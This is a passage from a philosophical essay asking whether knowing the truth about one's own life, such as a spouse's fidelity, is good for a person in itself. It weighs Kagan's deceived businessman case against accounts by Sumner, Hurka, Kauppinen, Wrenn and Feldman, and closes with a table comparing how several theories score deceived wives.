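Both judgments have some appeal, and both can be true if unknown facts can harm people but not benefit them. L. W. Sumner's theory of authentic happiness roughly implies this, as Hawkins explains. On this theory, a person must be happy to be doing well, and her happiness doesn't fully count if it depends on false information. So she can be worse off than she thinks, but not better off. With the numbers used above, such a view would give the four cases 10, −10, −10 and 0, before adding anything for knowledge. If knowledge is worth 4, telling the deceived wife still does her good.

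Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, defends the conditional claim for benefits. On this version of desire theory, a person benefits from a fulfilled desire only while she is aware that it is fulfilled. In one example, an author under a repressive regime wants above all to have his manuscript published. A friend smuggles it abroad, where it is very well received, but the author never hears of its success. Forrester thinks the author gains nothing, just as Parfit gains nothing when the stranger he once met recovers from his illness. Parfit's explanation is that the stranger's recovery is not a fact about Parfit's life. That explanation doesn't cover the author, because the book is part of his life. If the author also gains nothing, Forrester's explanation is better because it covers both cases.

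Forrester's further arguments are less convincing. In one, Ann and Beth are twins with the same desires, including a desire for their town to refurbish its park. The town is doing so, but only Ann is aware of it. Forrester judges that Ann is better off and says that only a requirement of awareness can explain this. But if the park matters enough to count as part of the twins' lives, the knowledge claim explains it as well, since Ann knows something about her town that Beth doesn't. A hedonist can explain it too, because Forrester says that Ann's awareness adds something positive to her mental life. Forrester also argues that anyone who rejects the requirement should gladly accept a dollar to forget that all their desires are fulfilled. That is a problem for someone who accepts only the events claim and has no desire to know. Someone who also accepts the knowledge claim would refuse the dollar,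 because she would lose something good by forgetting.

On Forrester's view, knowledge is necessary for well-being but not good in itself. Nothing can benefit a person unless she knows about it, but knowing about a disappointment does not make her life better. Someone can accept this view and still deny that the deceived wife would gain anything by learning the truth.

The events claim also faces a difficulty about death. Parfit imagines that the lives of the exile's children go badly only after he has died. If it doesn't matter that a living exile never hears of his failure, it is hard to see why his death should matter, since it only ensures that he will never know. Parfit concludes that a Success Theorist should say the children's misfortunes make his life worse. On the conditional claim, the dead can be neither harmed nor benefited, because they can no longer learn anything. Hawkins regards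 that as an improvement, though she acknowledges that not everyone will. She remains undecided between the events and conditional claims, and is more confident that the knowledge claim is plausible.

### Must a harm change the person?

Kagan's argument that a benefit must change a person's mind or body threatens all three claims. It relies on a distinction between intrinsic and relational properties. A person's height and beliefs are intrinsic, or non-relational, because they do not consist in how she stands to anything else. Being the wife of an unfaithful man is relational, because it depends on what someone else does. Kagan holds that changes in merely relational properties cannot be what is ultimately good for a person. *Welfare and the Good Life* (2005), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, quotes Kagan's reason, which is that otherwise "there would be nothing in it for him".

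Kagan's premise that only facts about a person's mind and body can affect her well-being is clearly plausible when it excludes trivial relations. Parfit points out that when he cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut. Nobody would think that this affected how well Confucius's life went. But the premise excludes far more than trivial relations, including knowledge, because a wife who knows that her husband is faithful can be exactly like a deceived wife in mind and body.

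Hawkins finds the premise that a benefit has to change the person less compelling for knowledge than for events a person never hears of. She suspects that people accept it because of the examples they have in mind. She imagines secretly fulfilling another woman's desire, knowing that the woman will never find out. Calling this a benefit to the woman sounds very odd, and someone thinking of such cases will readily agree with the premise. Kagan encourages readers to think of them by leading up to his argument with an account of how desire theories came to replace hedonism. Hawkins's diagnosis doesn't refute the premise, but it suggests that the intuitions behind it count mainly against the events claim.

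One could also weaken the premise. Perhaps a benefit must make some difference in the person but need not consist entirely of that difference. When a runner learns that she has won a race, her mind changes. On this weaker premise, the victory itself benefits her, but only because she knows about it. Hawkins notes that one can therefore hold that anything affecting well-being must enter a person's experience and still deny that experience is all that matters. This view keeps much of what is attractive in Kagan's thought and still allows the undeceived wife to be better off than the deceived one.

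Chappell came to think that the argument depends on confusing two meanings of "affect". *Confusing Welfare and Happiness* (2009), a later post, distinguishes events that alter a person's intrinsic properties from events that she has self-interested reason to care about. Being subtly mocked without noticing does not affect her in the first sense, but it may well affect her in the second, which is the one that concerns well-being. This identifies the step that Kagan needs to defend, but it doesn't show that he is wrong, because a hedonist can deny that anyone has self-interested reason to care about mockery she will never notice.

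John Bronsteen, one of the legal scholars whose defence of hedonism Chappell was criticising, replied in the comments that it is rational to prefer not to be mocked, but that this preference is about something other than one's own well-being, like a wish that a rare squirrel in Sri Lanka should survive. Chappell asked for whose sake it would then be good not to be mocked. The wish is hardly altruistic, since it makes little difference to anyone else, and it is hard to see a good answer to Chappell's question that doesn't mention the person being mocked. They also disagreed, with no survey evidence on either side, about someone who spends much of her life protecting the squirrels, then moves abroad and never hears of them again. Chappell expected most people to think that the squirrels' survival now matters to how well her life went, while Bronsteen thought her effort made no difference.

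Nagel had already called it arbitrary to limit what is good or bad for a man to his non-relational properties at particular times. His main example is an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. This is a terrible misfortune, although the man doesn't mind it, and we can see how terrible only by comparing him with what he was and could have been. The example works well against hedonism but less well against Kagan, who can point out that the injury changed the man's brain and mind. To cover cases like Delphine's, Nagel has to add that being deceived, despised or betrayed is a misfortune even when it changes nothing in the victim, which is the claim Kagan argues against.

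In a footnote, Kagan suggests that being well off may differ from having a life that goes well. A person may be nothing more than a mind and a body, but her life plausibly includes her marriage and her work. On this view, Delphine could be perfectly well off while her life was going badly. Kagan adds that if well-being is this limited, it may also matter less than people usually suppose. Chappell doubts that much more than a choice of words would then be in dispute. He also describes a mother who cares above all about her son's welfare, and Chappell thinks it would be insane for her to plug him into an experience machine. If Kagan is right, she may still refuse for her son's sake, but she would have to say that she wants his life to go well, not that she wants him to be well off.

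## Why might knowing about your own life be good in itself?

Even if Kagan is wrong, and a person's relations to the world outside her can affect how well off she is, it takes a separate argument to show that knowing the truth about her own life is one of the relations that benefit her.

Objective-list theorists give the shortest answer, which is to put knowledge on the list. Parfit's entry is "knowledge". In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker's is "knowledge of important matters", and he follows the philosopher Thomas Hurka in thinking that wide-ranging, explanatory knowledge is better than narrow, shallow knowledge. On this view, the basic truths of biology matter more than the batting averages of a team's middling players in one month thirty-three years ago. By that standard alone, most facts about a marriage would seem fairly unimportant too. Hooker avoids this result because the priority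 he gives to self-knowledge can extend to things closely connected to oneself, as a husband surely is. But he doesn't explain why the connection adds value, and expects readers to agree that it does.

In *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, Antti Kauppinen (2022) finds it disappointing that list theories stop explaining so soon. He also thinks that lists leave people without guidance. Beliefs can be false, unjustified, true by luck, trivial, partial or unconnected to anything else the person believes, and a list theorist can rank these failings only by consulting "a jumble of intuitions". Fletcher and other list theorists reply that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere. This is fair, since a hedonist can't say why pleasure is good for people either. But plenty of people doubt that useless knowledge is good for people, while hardly anyone doubts that pleasure is.

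List theories also have to explain how their goods combine. Hurka (2019) asks whether, if the goods simply add up, impressive enough knowledge could make up for a complete absence of pleasure. If it could, a joyless man with a superb grasp of his own wretched life would be doing well, which is hard to believe. Parfit suggested that knowledge and the other goods benefit only a person who also wants them. This makes the joyless man less of a problem for the theory, but it also makes the value of knowledge depend partly on the person's attitudes.

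### Two directions of one connection

Hurka (2024) tries to explain why knowledge and achievement are both good. He treats them as parallel goods because each involves a match between a person's mind and the world. Knowledge requires her beliefs to fit the facts, while achievement requires her to make the world fit her goal. Kauppinen describes the value that the two share as a rational connection to reality.

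A true belief has its full value only if it is also knowledge. To know something, a person must believe it on good evidence, and the fact itself must help to explain why she has that evidence. Suppose a husband treats his wife tenderly, and she concludes that he loves her. If he treats her that way because he loves her, his love helps to explain her evidence. But suppose he is putting on a show to impress her rich parents, and also loves her in a way that never affects his behaviour. Her belief is then reasonable and true, but his love doesn't explain her evidence. Hurka thinks such a belief has some value, though less than knowledge. He attributes the extra value of knowledge to the connection between truth and evidence, drawing on G. E. Moore's idea that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts.

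This account explains why the experience machine deprives a person of both knowledge and achievement, because it cuts her connection to reality in both directions. The deceived businessman was worse off in both respects too.

Kauppinen still wants to know what a person gains from a rational connection to reality if lucky success would bring her what she wants just as well. In a review of Hurka's *The Best Things in Life*, Kraut raises a related objection to Hurka's method, which often involves asking which of two worlds is better. In one comparison, everyone in the first world is selfish and people in the second are somewhat benevolent, but the first has better weather and less disease, so the two contain equal pleasure. Hurka expects readers to prefer the benevolent world and concludes that benevolence is good for the people who have it. Kraut replies that benevolence may be good only because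 it is the morally right way to feel, in which case it need not benefit the benevolent person.

The same problem arises for knowledge. A world whose inhabitants understand their own lives may be a better world even if none of them is better off for it. Hurka may not mind this much, because he has argued elsewhere that philosophers should drop "good for" and speak simply of what is good. But the businessman case is about what was good for the businessman, so someone who relies on Hurka's account there has to show that such knowledge is also good for the person who has it.

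### How much is "my wife loves me" worth?

In his book, Hurka distinguishes between knowledge of the outside world, knowledge of one's relation to things in that world, and knowledge of one's inner states, such as feelings and character traits. According to Uzych, in another review of *The Best Things in Life*, Hurka holds that knowledge of one's inner states lacks both the generality of science and the extra importance of knowing one's place in the world. The businessman knew his own feelings perfectly well but was wrong about his place in the world, so his case involves the knowledge to which Hurka gives extra importance.

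Hurka needs a way to rank truths. He recalls that Nozick once asked him in a job interview whether it was intrinsically good to know the number of grains of sand on Coney Island beach. In the lectures, Hurka answers that such knowledge has minimal value because it lacks generality. For him, a truth has intrinsic generality if it covers a lot of the world, as the laws of motion do. It has relative generality for a person if she has used it to explain many other truths. Hurka connects both kinds of generality with rational powers that other animals lack, whereas even dogs seem to know who is fond of them.

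Hurka ranks general knowledge more highly, and "My wife loves me" has almost no intrinsic generality because it concerns two people over a few decades. Kraut objects that this ranking favours theoretical physicists over historians. A biographer of Hitler is an expert on one small part of the world at one time, and she may insist that accidents explain more of what happened than general laws do. Kraut finds it unpalatable that her knowledge should be worth much less than a physicist's. A man who understands his own marriage unusually well would presumably rank even lower than the biographer.

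But the truth about a marriage has more relative generality than one might expect. Hurka points out that a single battle or court decision can explain many later events. On a smaller scale, a wife's love can explain why she turned down a job abroad, why she was so angry when her husband drove home drunk and why she puts up with his brother. In Hurka's simplest model, which he doesn't intend literally, each known truth is worth 1 unit, plus 1 for every other truth that the person has used it to explain. Seven unconnected truths are worth 7. If one of them explains the other six, it is worth 7 by itself and the total is 13. So if a man understands six things about his home life through his wife's love, his knowledge is worth nearly twice as much as knowledge of seven unconnected facts. Hurka also says explicitly that understanding a friend's personality can be valuable.

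Neither kind of generality can explain why it should matter whose marriage it is. A neighbour who has watched the couple for thirty years and explains the same six things in the same way also scores 13. If generality were all that counted, a thorough understanding of the marriage next door would have made up for the businessman's ignorance of his own. Anyone who thought his ignorance was bad for him has to reject that conclusion.

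In the last lecture, Hurka suggests that there is a special value in knowing facts about oneself or related to oneself, which would help here. He admits that this addition departs a little from a purely formal ranking. He suggests it while defending history and geography as school subjects, since facts about one's species and nation are also related to oneself. In *Event Summary*, an account of the lectures, Moore (2024) includes a person's relations among the things this value covers, so a marriage should qualify.

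The addition gives the right result about the neighbour, but Hurka doesn't say how large the special value is or how it combines with generality. If every truth about oneself had the same extra value, knowing the number of hairs on one's head would have it too. It seems more sensible to let the special value multiply the significance a truth already has. Then a physicist who is badly wrong about his marriage may still have more valuable knowledge overall than a man who is right about his marriage but ignorant of physics. Perhaps that is acceptable, since the physicist could be worse off in one respect and better off in another.

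The larger difficulty is that the extra value given to truths about oneself doesn't follow from Hurka's account, which it is supposed to complete. Hurka explained that knowledge is good because the mind matches the world, but a belief about one's own wife matches the world no better than an equally well-founded belief about someone else's wife. The extra value is therefore an unexplained addition, and Kauppinen's complaint about lists applies to it again.

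### What reason aims at

Kauppinen thinks perfectionists can do better, starting from their basic idea that what is good for a being is to flourish as the kind of being it fundamentally is. Traditional perfectionists, following Aristotle, took this to mean flourishing as a human being. Kauppinen objects that biologists no longer believe in a human essence, and that being a good specimen of humanity is very different from having a life that is good for oneself.

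Kauppinen therefore looks for what is fundamental to the individual person. Her desires and values are one candidate, but other people can implant these by manipulation or indoctrination. He prefers to define a person by how she responds to what she finds in herself. She treats some appearances as reasons to believe and some wants as reasons to act. He calls the capacities she uses to do this "self-defining". They include theoretical reason, practical reason and the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant feeling.

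Kauppinen thinks that to flourish, a person must exercise these capacities well and also succeed by the standard built into each of them. Von Kriegstein (2024) argues that one version of perfectionism cannot account for the value of knowledge, because knowledge requires success and that version does not distinguish sharply enough between success and failure. For example, a husband who reasons carefully from evidence his wife has faked may use his reason as skilfully as a husband whose evidence is genuine. If skilful use were all that mattered, the deception would not have made him worse off. Kauppinen can say that the deceived husband's reasoning failed to achieve its aim.

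According to Kauppinen, someone reasoning about a question wants to know what is true, why it is true and how it fits with the rest of what she believes. He concludes that theoretical reason aims at a competent grasp of some subject that is fundamental enough to contribute to a coherent, explanatory model of reality. One subject is more fundamental than another if it explains more, or if truths about the second hold because of truths about the first. Human biology is more fundamental than baseball in both ways. Kauppinen therefore identifies the good as understanding. Understanding car engines, unlike merely memorising facts about them, lets a person work out what would have happened if the choke had opened fully.

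This argument has more structure than Hooker's, but a defender of the knowledge claim may not want to accept its implications. Kauppinen accepts that true beliefs, justified beliefs and knowledge as such are not good for a person in themselves, and this includes knowledge of the significant facts of one's own life. People get a great deal of knowledge by looking or by being told, with hardly any reasoning. Suppose a woman has long wondered whether her husband was faithful while he worked overseas, and an old colleague of his tells her that he was. She now knows something important about her marriage, but if the knowledge adds nothing to her understanding, Kauppinen's theory gives it no value in itself for her.

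### Can a person understand her own life?

One could try to recover most of what is lost by treating a person's own life as a subject she can understand, though Kauppinen doesn't develop this idea. A marriage is at least as complex as a car engine. A woman who understands hers can say why her husband goes quiet when money comes up, and what would probably have happened if she had insisted on moving back to her home town. The businessman couldn't reliably answer such questions about his own family. He may have known thousands of facts about them, including birthdays, allergies and favourite films, but he explained their behaviour by an affection they didn't feel.

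It is less clear that one person's life is a fundamental enough subject. It explains very little outside itself, and many truths about it hold because of more general truths about human psychology. But Kauppinen judges that it is better for a person to reason well and understand chess deeply than to reason badly and stumble upon an equally good grasp of atomic physics. He also thinks imperfect forms of understanding can be positively good for someone. So a well-reasoned understanding of one's own life should be worth something, perhaps about as much as an understanding of chess.

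That will hardly satisfy people who feel that the businessman missed something important. The problem of the neighbour also returns, because the aim of theoretical reason does not make one's own marriage a better thing to know about than hers. This is slightly odd for a theory that began with what defines the individual person. Kauppinen does say that understanding oneself and one's surroundings is particularly valuable for action, and that reaching this understanding can be a worthwhile achievement. But the value he has in mind comes from what the understanding enables a person to do, so a widow with no decisions left to make about her marriage would not get it.

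He also briefly mentions an exception, which seems to be the most promising part of the paper for this question. Suppose friendship is good in itself. It is hard to see how two people could be friends if one of them didn't correctly believe that the other was well disposed toward her. If so, the true belief is part of the friendship and not only a cause of it, and someone who lacks the belief lacks part of something that is good for her. This explains why knowing the truth about one's own marriage has a value that knowing the truth about the neighbours' marriage doesn't, since one's beliefs are part of only one's own relationships.

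But the exception applies much better to good news than to bad. In Hawkins's fourth case, a wife doesn't know that her husband is faithful. If she thinks he is cheating on her, their marriage lacks the trust that a good marriage contains, and learning the truth would supply it. In the third case, he really is unfaithful. Telling her would correct her belief but wouldn't give her a good marriage, because his part would still be missing. The argument therefore supports the value of knowing that one is loved, but not of knowing that one isn't. In that respect it is closer to Hawkins's conditional claim than to the knowledge claim.

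### Facing facts and being in touch with what is good

The philosopher Neera Badhwar gives the truth about one's own life a more central place. She holds that well-being is happiness in an objectively worthwhile life, and that such a life requires "reality-orientation", roughly a settled disposition to seek and face the truth about one's own life and human life in general. She connects this disposition closely with autonomy. A woman who refuses to think about why her husband is never home has, to some extent, stopped directing her own life, and even a deep understanding of her neighbours' troubles would not make up for this.

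This view handles the neighbour better than Hurka's ranking does, and it is clearly appealing in cases of self-deception. It fits Kagan's case less well. The businessman may have been willing to face facts but had a family that was good at hiding them. If so, and if the disposition is what matters, he lost nothing by being wrong. Anyone who says he still did worse needs a further argument that finding the truth is good, in addition to being honest with oneself. The natural argument is that the point of facing reality is to see it correctly, but that is very close to what the hedonist denies.

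Adam Lovett and Stefan Riedener defend an account of welfare that applies more directly to the businessman. On their view, a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she is in contact with things that are good in themselves, not merely good for someone. Knowledge is one natural form of contact. A man who knows that his wife loves him is in contact with something valuable, while the businessman only seemed to be. On this account, something that is simply good becomes good for a particular person when she is in contact with it, which fills the gap that Kraut found.

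The account's implications for unwelcome truths are less clear. An affair is presumably bad, so learning of it would seem to put the wife in contact with something bad. A defender could reply that the affair was in contact with her life all along, or that understanding her situation is good in itself, whatever the situation is. The second reply would support the claim that knowing about your own life is good in itself, but mostly by assuming it.

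### Taking self-knowledge away

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues for the value of self-knowledge by asking readers to imagine removing it from the world while keeping everything else, especially people's happiness, as constant as possible. He also asks them to imagine adding a lot of it. He thinks something valuable would be lost in the first case and gained in the second. By contrast, he suggests that people wouldn't care about adding or removing iron in a distant planet's core unless it affected somebody.

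Quassim Cassam holds that self-knowledge has only derivative value, so it is worth having to the extent that it helps bring about something else, such as happiness. He is sceptical of what he calls "high road" arguments, which explain the value of self-knowledge by linking it to high ideals such as authenticity or a unified life. A sceptic can reply that people manage to live authentic and unified lives without much self-knowledge. Self-knowledge may make it easier to live up to such ideals, but that would make it useful, as a good memory is, rather than good in itself. On some views, it can even get in the way.

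The subtraction test at least addresses Cassam's view, since it tries to remove the further benefits of self-knowledge. Schwitzgebel concedes that the instructions are vague and that the test reveals only what he values. A third problem comes from his own theory of self-knowledge. He thinks that knowing one is an extravert consists largely of being disposed to behave in certain ways, such as sincerely saying so, accepting party invitations in the expectation of a good time, and not being surprised to find oneself laughing in a crowd. Schwitzgebel recognises that, on this theory, nobody can remove self-knowledge and leave these dispositions in place. Readers who feel that the loss would be terrible may then be reacting to the loss of many practical abilities, as Cassam would expect. Schwitzgebel answers that this whole pattern of responding to facts about oneself is central to a rich, meaningful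 life and valuable in its own right. Readers who already share Cassam's doubts will probably want more argument for this claim.

The test is also limited in two ways in what it could establish about well-being. Schwitzgebel is mainly asking whether the universe is better with self-knowledge in it, so Kraut's objection to Hurka applies to him too. And the knowledge in his examples is mostly about a person's own psychology, whereas the businessman was wrong about other people. Another of Schwitzgebel's arguments is closer to the businessman's case. He says that if it is intrinsically good to know the motives, values and attitudes of one's friends and family, it would be strange if knowing one's own were an exception, since one is rather close to oneself. But this argument assumes that knowing these things about friends and family is intrinsically good, which is the point in dispute in the businessman's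 case.

### What price should anyone pay for a truth?

Chase Wrenn, in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, doubts that the truth of a belief has much value in itself. He tests the idea on what philosophers call pointless truths, which are not worth believing for any reason except, possibly, that they are true. One example is whether the number of blades of grass in his back yard is prime, which nobody wants to know. Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch reply that we ignore such questions only because we are busy, and that it would be better to know the answer if finding out took no effort. They appeal to omniscience, and Wrenn agrees that a being who knows everything seems better in some way than one who knows everything except the pointless truths.

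But Wrenn thinks this shows very little, because everyone has other needs. Someone who won't give up a bite of chocolate cake to save the *Mona Lisa* is making a mistake about value, but someone who won't put up with a ten-minute headache to learn about the grass is not, even if the offer is a million pointless truths. He concludes that truth is at best the least of all intrinsic goods. He suspects that it is not an intrinsic good at all, and that people care about truth for its own sake partly because doing so benefits them and partly because they have come to value for itself something that was originally useful.

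A defender of the knowledge claim can accept much of this. Wrenn's argument is about the truth of beliefs, and he allows that knowledge and understanding could be worth more. He sees nothing wrong with preferring to know two pointless truths rather than merely believe three hundred. His argument from large numbers is also questionable, because it works only if each new truth adds as much value as the one before. Wrenn insists on this because he thinks something's intrinsic value can't depend on its relations to other things. Hurka, however, holds that additional truths of the same kind add less and less value, because he thinks it is better to know a variety of things. On his view, knowing a million facts about grass may well be worth less than avoiding a headache, even if knowing the first was worth something.

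Wrenn's examples are also very unlike the businessman's case. He calls a truth pointless for a person if believing it has no value for her apart from its being true. A widow might never have learned whether her husband loved her, and if the answer would change neither her feelings nor any decision, it is a pointless truth for her. If she could learn it by enduring a ten-minute headache and declined just to avoid the headache, many people would think she was undervaluing something. They would not think so if the question were about grass.

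Wrenn could answer that they are secretly imagining the relief or grief she would feel, because he thinks satisfaction explains most of the appeal of useless answers. They may also be judging that she didn't care enough about her husband. So this case is less secure than the one about the *Mona Lisa*. But if knowing would be good for the widow in itself, truth alone can't be the reason, because the answer about the grass would be just as true. The value would have to depend on what the truth is about.

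## Can theories based on a person's own attitudes explain its value?

Theories that base well-being on a person's own attitudes can explain why a widow may benefit more from knowing whether her husband loved her than from knowing how many blades of grass are in her yard, since she cares about her marriage and not about the grass. They can also explain why the truth about her own marriage should count for more than the truth about her neighbours' marriage, which Hurka and Kauppinen found hard to explain. They have more trouble explaining why knowing the truth would be good for someone who doesn't mind being wrong about her life, or who would rather not know.

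### Happiness that would survive the facts

L. W. Sumner worked out a theory of this kind in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He holds that a person does well to the extent that she is authentically happy. By happiness he means satisfaction with one's life. As Hawkins (2008) explains in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, a satisfied person judges that her life measures up to her standards and also feels it to be rewarding. For her happiness to be authentic, it must be autonomous and informed. It is autonomous if her standards are her own and don't come from indoctrination or exploitation.

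Sumner added the information condition because of people like the deceived businessman, who seems to be satisfied with a life he isn't living. The condition is counterfactual. A person's happiness is informed if no further information would change her evaluation of her life, even if she never receives that information.

Suppose that Nina and Ruth both have husbands who are secretly unfaithful, and that both would rate their satisfaction with life at 8 out of 10. If Nina learned of her husband's affair, she would say that her marriage had been a sham, and her rating would fall to 2. If Ruth learned of her husband's affair, she would be a little surprised, but she would still think her life was as good as she had supposed and rate it 8. So Ruth's happiness is informed and Nina's isn't, even though neither knows about her husband's affair.

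According to Mathison's thesis *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018), the size of the correction depends on how much the truth would bother the person. So Nina's well-being is 2 and Ruth's is 8. In effect, each woman is as well off as she would say she was if she knew the facts, even if she never learns them. Her actual rating does not affect the result. A third wife, whose husband is faithful, gets full credit for her happiness even if she has never thought about whether he is. Hawkins counts the theory as a version of the events claim because it explains how facts that Nina never learns can make her life worse. However, it gives no value to knowing those facts.

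Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, states the condition more strictly, requiring that a person's happiness in the parts of her life that matter to her not rest on false beliefs. Ruth might fail that test, because she believes that her husband is faithful. But Petersen also reports that, on Sumner's view, a deceived man who later learns the truth may decide that his life was great anyway, in which case it was. The counterfactual version covers this case with a single rule. It also fits better with Sumner's reasons for rejecting a simple requirement of truth. Sumner was religious as a young man, and Mathison writes that when Sumner stopped believing in God, he did not conclude that his believing years had gone worse for him than he had thought at the time.

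### Before and after she finds out

Suppose Nina learns of the affair. Her satisfaction falls from 8 to 2, but on Sumner's theory her well-being was already 2, so it doesn't change. Mathison imagines the businessman telling his story to a bartender, who replies that he is no worse off now than before he found out. It is odd for a theory that starts from people's own view of their lives to imply that the bartender is right. Mathison suggests making only half of the correction, which would put Nina at 5 before the discovery and at 2 after it. Her well-being would then fall when she finds out, which is more sensible, but the theory gives no reason to choose a half over a third or nine tenths.

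Sumner may have a better reply, which depends on what the facts are supposed to change. Learning of the affair could change how Nina feels from then on, or what she thinks of the years before. She might be devastated and still say that those had been good years. In a passage that Petersen quotes, Sumner says of people who reassess their lives in retrospect that their reaction "is surely up to us". If this later judgment determines how well the deceived years went, then Nina can stand by them or disown them. If she stands by them, they were worth 8 to her and the discovery makes her much worse off. If she disowns them, she was already at 2. This second result is less strange than it first seemed, because Nina herself would now say that she had been doing badly all along.

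The same distinction helps with a case that Petersen designed as a counterexample. A stranger points a gun at a man, tells him he will die at the count of ten, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy. If the man had known this, he would just have run, so his terror depended on missing information. Petersen concludes that, on Sumner's theory, we can't say the man was badly off during the count, which is very hard to believe. But a man who learns about the toy afterwards is unlikely to decide that those ten seconds were fine. If his later verdict is the one that matters, then on Sumner's theory those seconds were as bad for him as they felt.

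Mathison instead concludes from similar cases, such as Romeo's grief over Juliet when she is only asleep, that Sumner should drop the information condition for unhappiness. He acknowledges that this would fit poorly with Sumner's reason for the condition, which was to ensure that people are evaluating their actual lives. Sumner could discount false happiness but not false unhappiness without a special rule if people tend to disown false joys but not false terrors when they look back. Neither Petersen nor Mathison offers data on whether they do.

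Petersen adds that, if Sumner were right, none of us would know whether our lives currently contain any well-being. Sumner can accept much of this. Anyone who thinks Kagan's businessman did badly already believes that people can be wrong about how well they are doing.

Missing information can also leave someone less happy than the facts would make her. In one of Mathison's examples, Tina has just finished fourth in an Olympic race, her best result, and doesn't know that the three athletes ahead of her are about to lose their places for doping. If being informed were only an added requirement on happiness, correcting for her ignorance could never make her well-being higher than the happiness she feels. But Sumner has told Mathison that the correction can also raise well-being, so Tina is already doing as well as she will feel when she hears the news. Mathison objects that Tina then has a high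 level of well-being without the authentic happiness that well-being is supposed to consist in.

This objection seems right, and Tina's case also counts against another part of the theory. Sumner holds that nothing can make a person better or worse off unless it enters her experience. Mathison thinks that even the correction for the businessman breaks this rule, since his experience is the same whether or not his wife loves him. Sumner could reply that experience is necessary for well-being but isn't all that matters. On this view, only the businessman's happiness has any value, and how much of it counts depends on the facts. That reply doesn't work for Tina, because her medal adds something that is not yet in her experience.

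Letting later verdicts decide also creates a problem, because people change their minds. Petersen describes someone who learns the truth about an earlier period of her life and concludes that it contained no well-being. Later, when her values have changed, she decides that it did. Both verdicts are informed and autonomous, and Petersen finds nothing in Sumner's theory that determines which is authoritative. If the latest verdict always decides, how good Nina's forties were for her could keep changing until she dies.

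A more attractive answer is to hold her values fixed. The condition is meant to correct for missing facts, and in Petersen's example the second change of mind comes from new values, not new facts. So we should ask what Nina would have said about her life in her forties if she had judged the actual facts by the standards she held then. There may be no precise answer, since finding out about an affair can itself change what a person values. But the value of those years would at least no longer change with her later moods.

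### How far is it up to her?

Ruth is the harder case for Sumner. *Authentic Happiness* (Bognar 2010) distinguishes moderate from extreme versions of subjectivism and argues that Sumner's conditions of authenticity commit him to an extreme one. His information condition could have this result. Such a condition seems meant to keep a person's own opinion from settling how well she is doing, but Sumner lets her decide how much the information matters. The deception that lowers Nina's well-being by six points therefore doesn't lower Ruth's at all.

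Sumner would probably accept the description and deny that it is a criticism. He rejected a stricter condition because it would prescribe how much people should care about their mistakes, and "that is for them to decide" (quoted in Tupa, 2010, *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare*). Tupa argues that Sumner's own arguments lead to a slightly but significantly different theory, and that Sumner's account has several counterintuitive implications. Tupa considers relevant a case from the philosopher David Boonin, who assumes that a rape reduces a woman's well-being even if she never learns of it. Sumner can usually agree, because nearly anyone would be devastated to learn of such a thing. But he has to explain the harm by her likely reaction. If she would take the news calmly, he would have to say that the rape had not harmed her, which hardly anyone will believe.

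Sumner's other condition, autonomy, may help with some people who aren't bothered by the truth. He introduced it for people whose standards have been lowered or distorted by exploitation or indoctrination. A woman might take an affair calmly, for example, because years of contempt have taught her to expect nothing better. But Hawkins argues that the condition concerns only the social origins of a person's values, and discusses Quoyle, the main character of Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*. Quoyle goes on adoring his wife although she openly sleeps with other men and takes his money. More information wouldn't help him, because he already knows what she does. His inability to see how badly she treats him has deep psychological roots, which the autonomy condition doesn't address.

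Even where the condition does apply, it conflicts with Sumner's own standard for a theory of well-being. In his book, Sumner requires a complete theory to give everyone's level of well-being in any situation. But he has confirmed to Mathison that a person who lacks autonomy has no authentic level of happiness, so his theory leaves that person's well-being undefined.

The autonomy condition does not help if Ruth's indifference is entirely her own. In *Happiness*, Badhwar objects that Sumner's theory allows even "paradigmatically inauthentic people to count as authentic", and proposes an objective standard of authenticity instead. By such a standard, not caring whether one's marriage is a sham could itself count against a person. Many readers will prefer this verdict on Ruth, but someone who adopts the standard for that reason is no longer explaining the value of truth by Ruth's own attitudes.

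The subjective approach can also seem too harsh. Petersen imagines two patients, each with about three months to live, and a visitor who has time to see only one of them. A visit would overjoy the first patient, because he would wrongly think the visitor liked him. If he knew that the visitor disliked him and had come only to avoid a bad conscience, he would say the visit had done nothing for him. The second patient already knows this, and a visit would cheer him up slightly. Sumner believes that well-being is the only thing that matters morally, so it seems he must ignore the first man's joy and consider only the second man's small improvement.

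Sumner mentions the possibility that inauthentic happiness makes some contribution to well-being. Petersen replies that information would then no longer be strictly necessary for well-being, but this is a small concession, and it is already part of any theory that makes corrections by degree. The more serious problem is that the first patient himself judges the visit worthless. To give his joy any weight, Sumner would have to overrule him, just as a critic who thinks that Ruth is badly off has to overrule her.

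### Pleasure in what is real

The hedonist Fred Feldman has described a theory, truth-adjusted hedonism, that does overrule people like Ruth. He takes pleasure to be an attitude, not a sensation, so a person is always pleased *about* something, such as her husband's fidelity or the weather, and she can be right or wrong about it. On truth-adjusted hedonism, pleasure in a state of affairs is worth more if that state of affairs is real. Mathison stresses that, unlike on Sumner's theory, the correction is the same for everyone who is equally mistaken, however little they would mind.

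Suppose Nina and Ruth both take all their pleasure in their husbands' fidelity, and pleasure in something false counts for half. If they learn that their husbands are unfaithful, Nina is left with 2 units of pleasure in other things, while Ruth becomes just as pleased with her actual marriage. The theories then give the following levels of well-being.

| | Nina before finding out | Nina after | Ruth before finding out | Ruth after |
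|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hedonism | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Authentic happiness | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Authentic happiness with half the correction | 5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Truth-adjusted hedonism | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Truth-adjusted hedonism is the only one of these theories on which anyone gains by finding out the truth. Ruth goes from 4 to 8 because her pleasure now has a real object, which makes it worth more, and not because her knowledge adds value. If her husband had been faithful, she would have been at 8 all along without learning anything.

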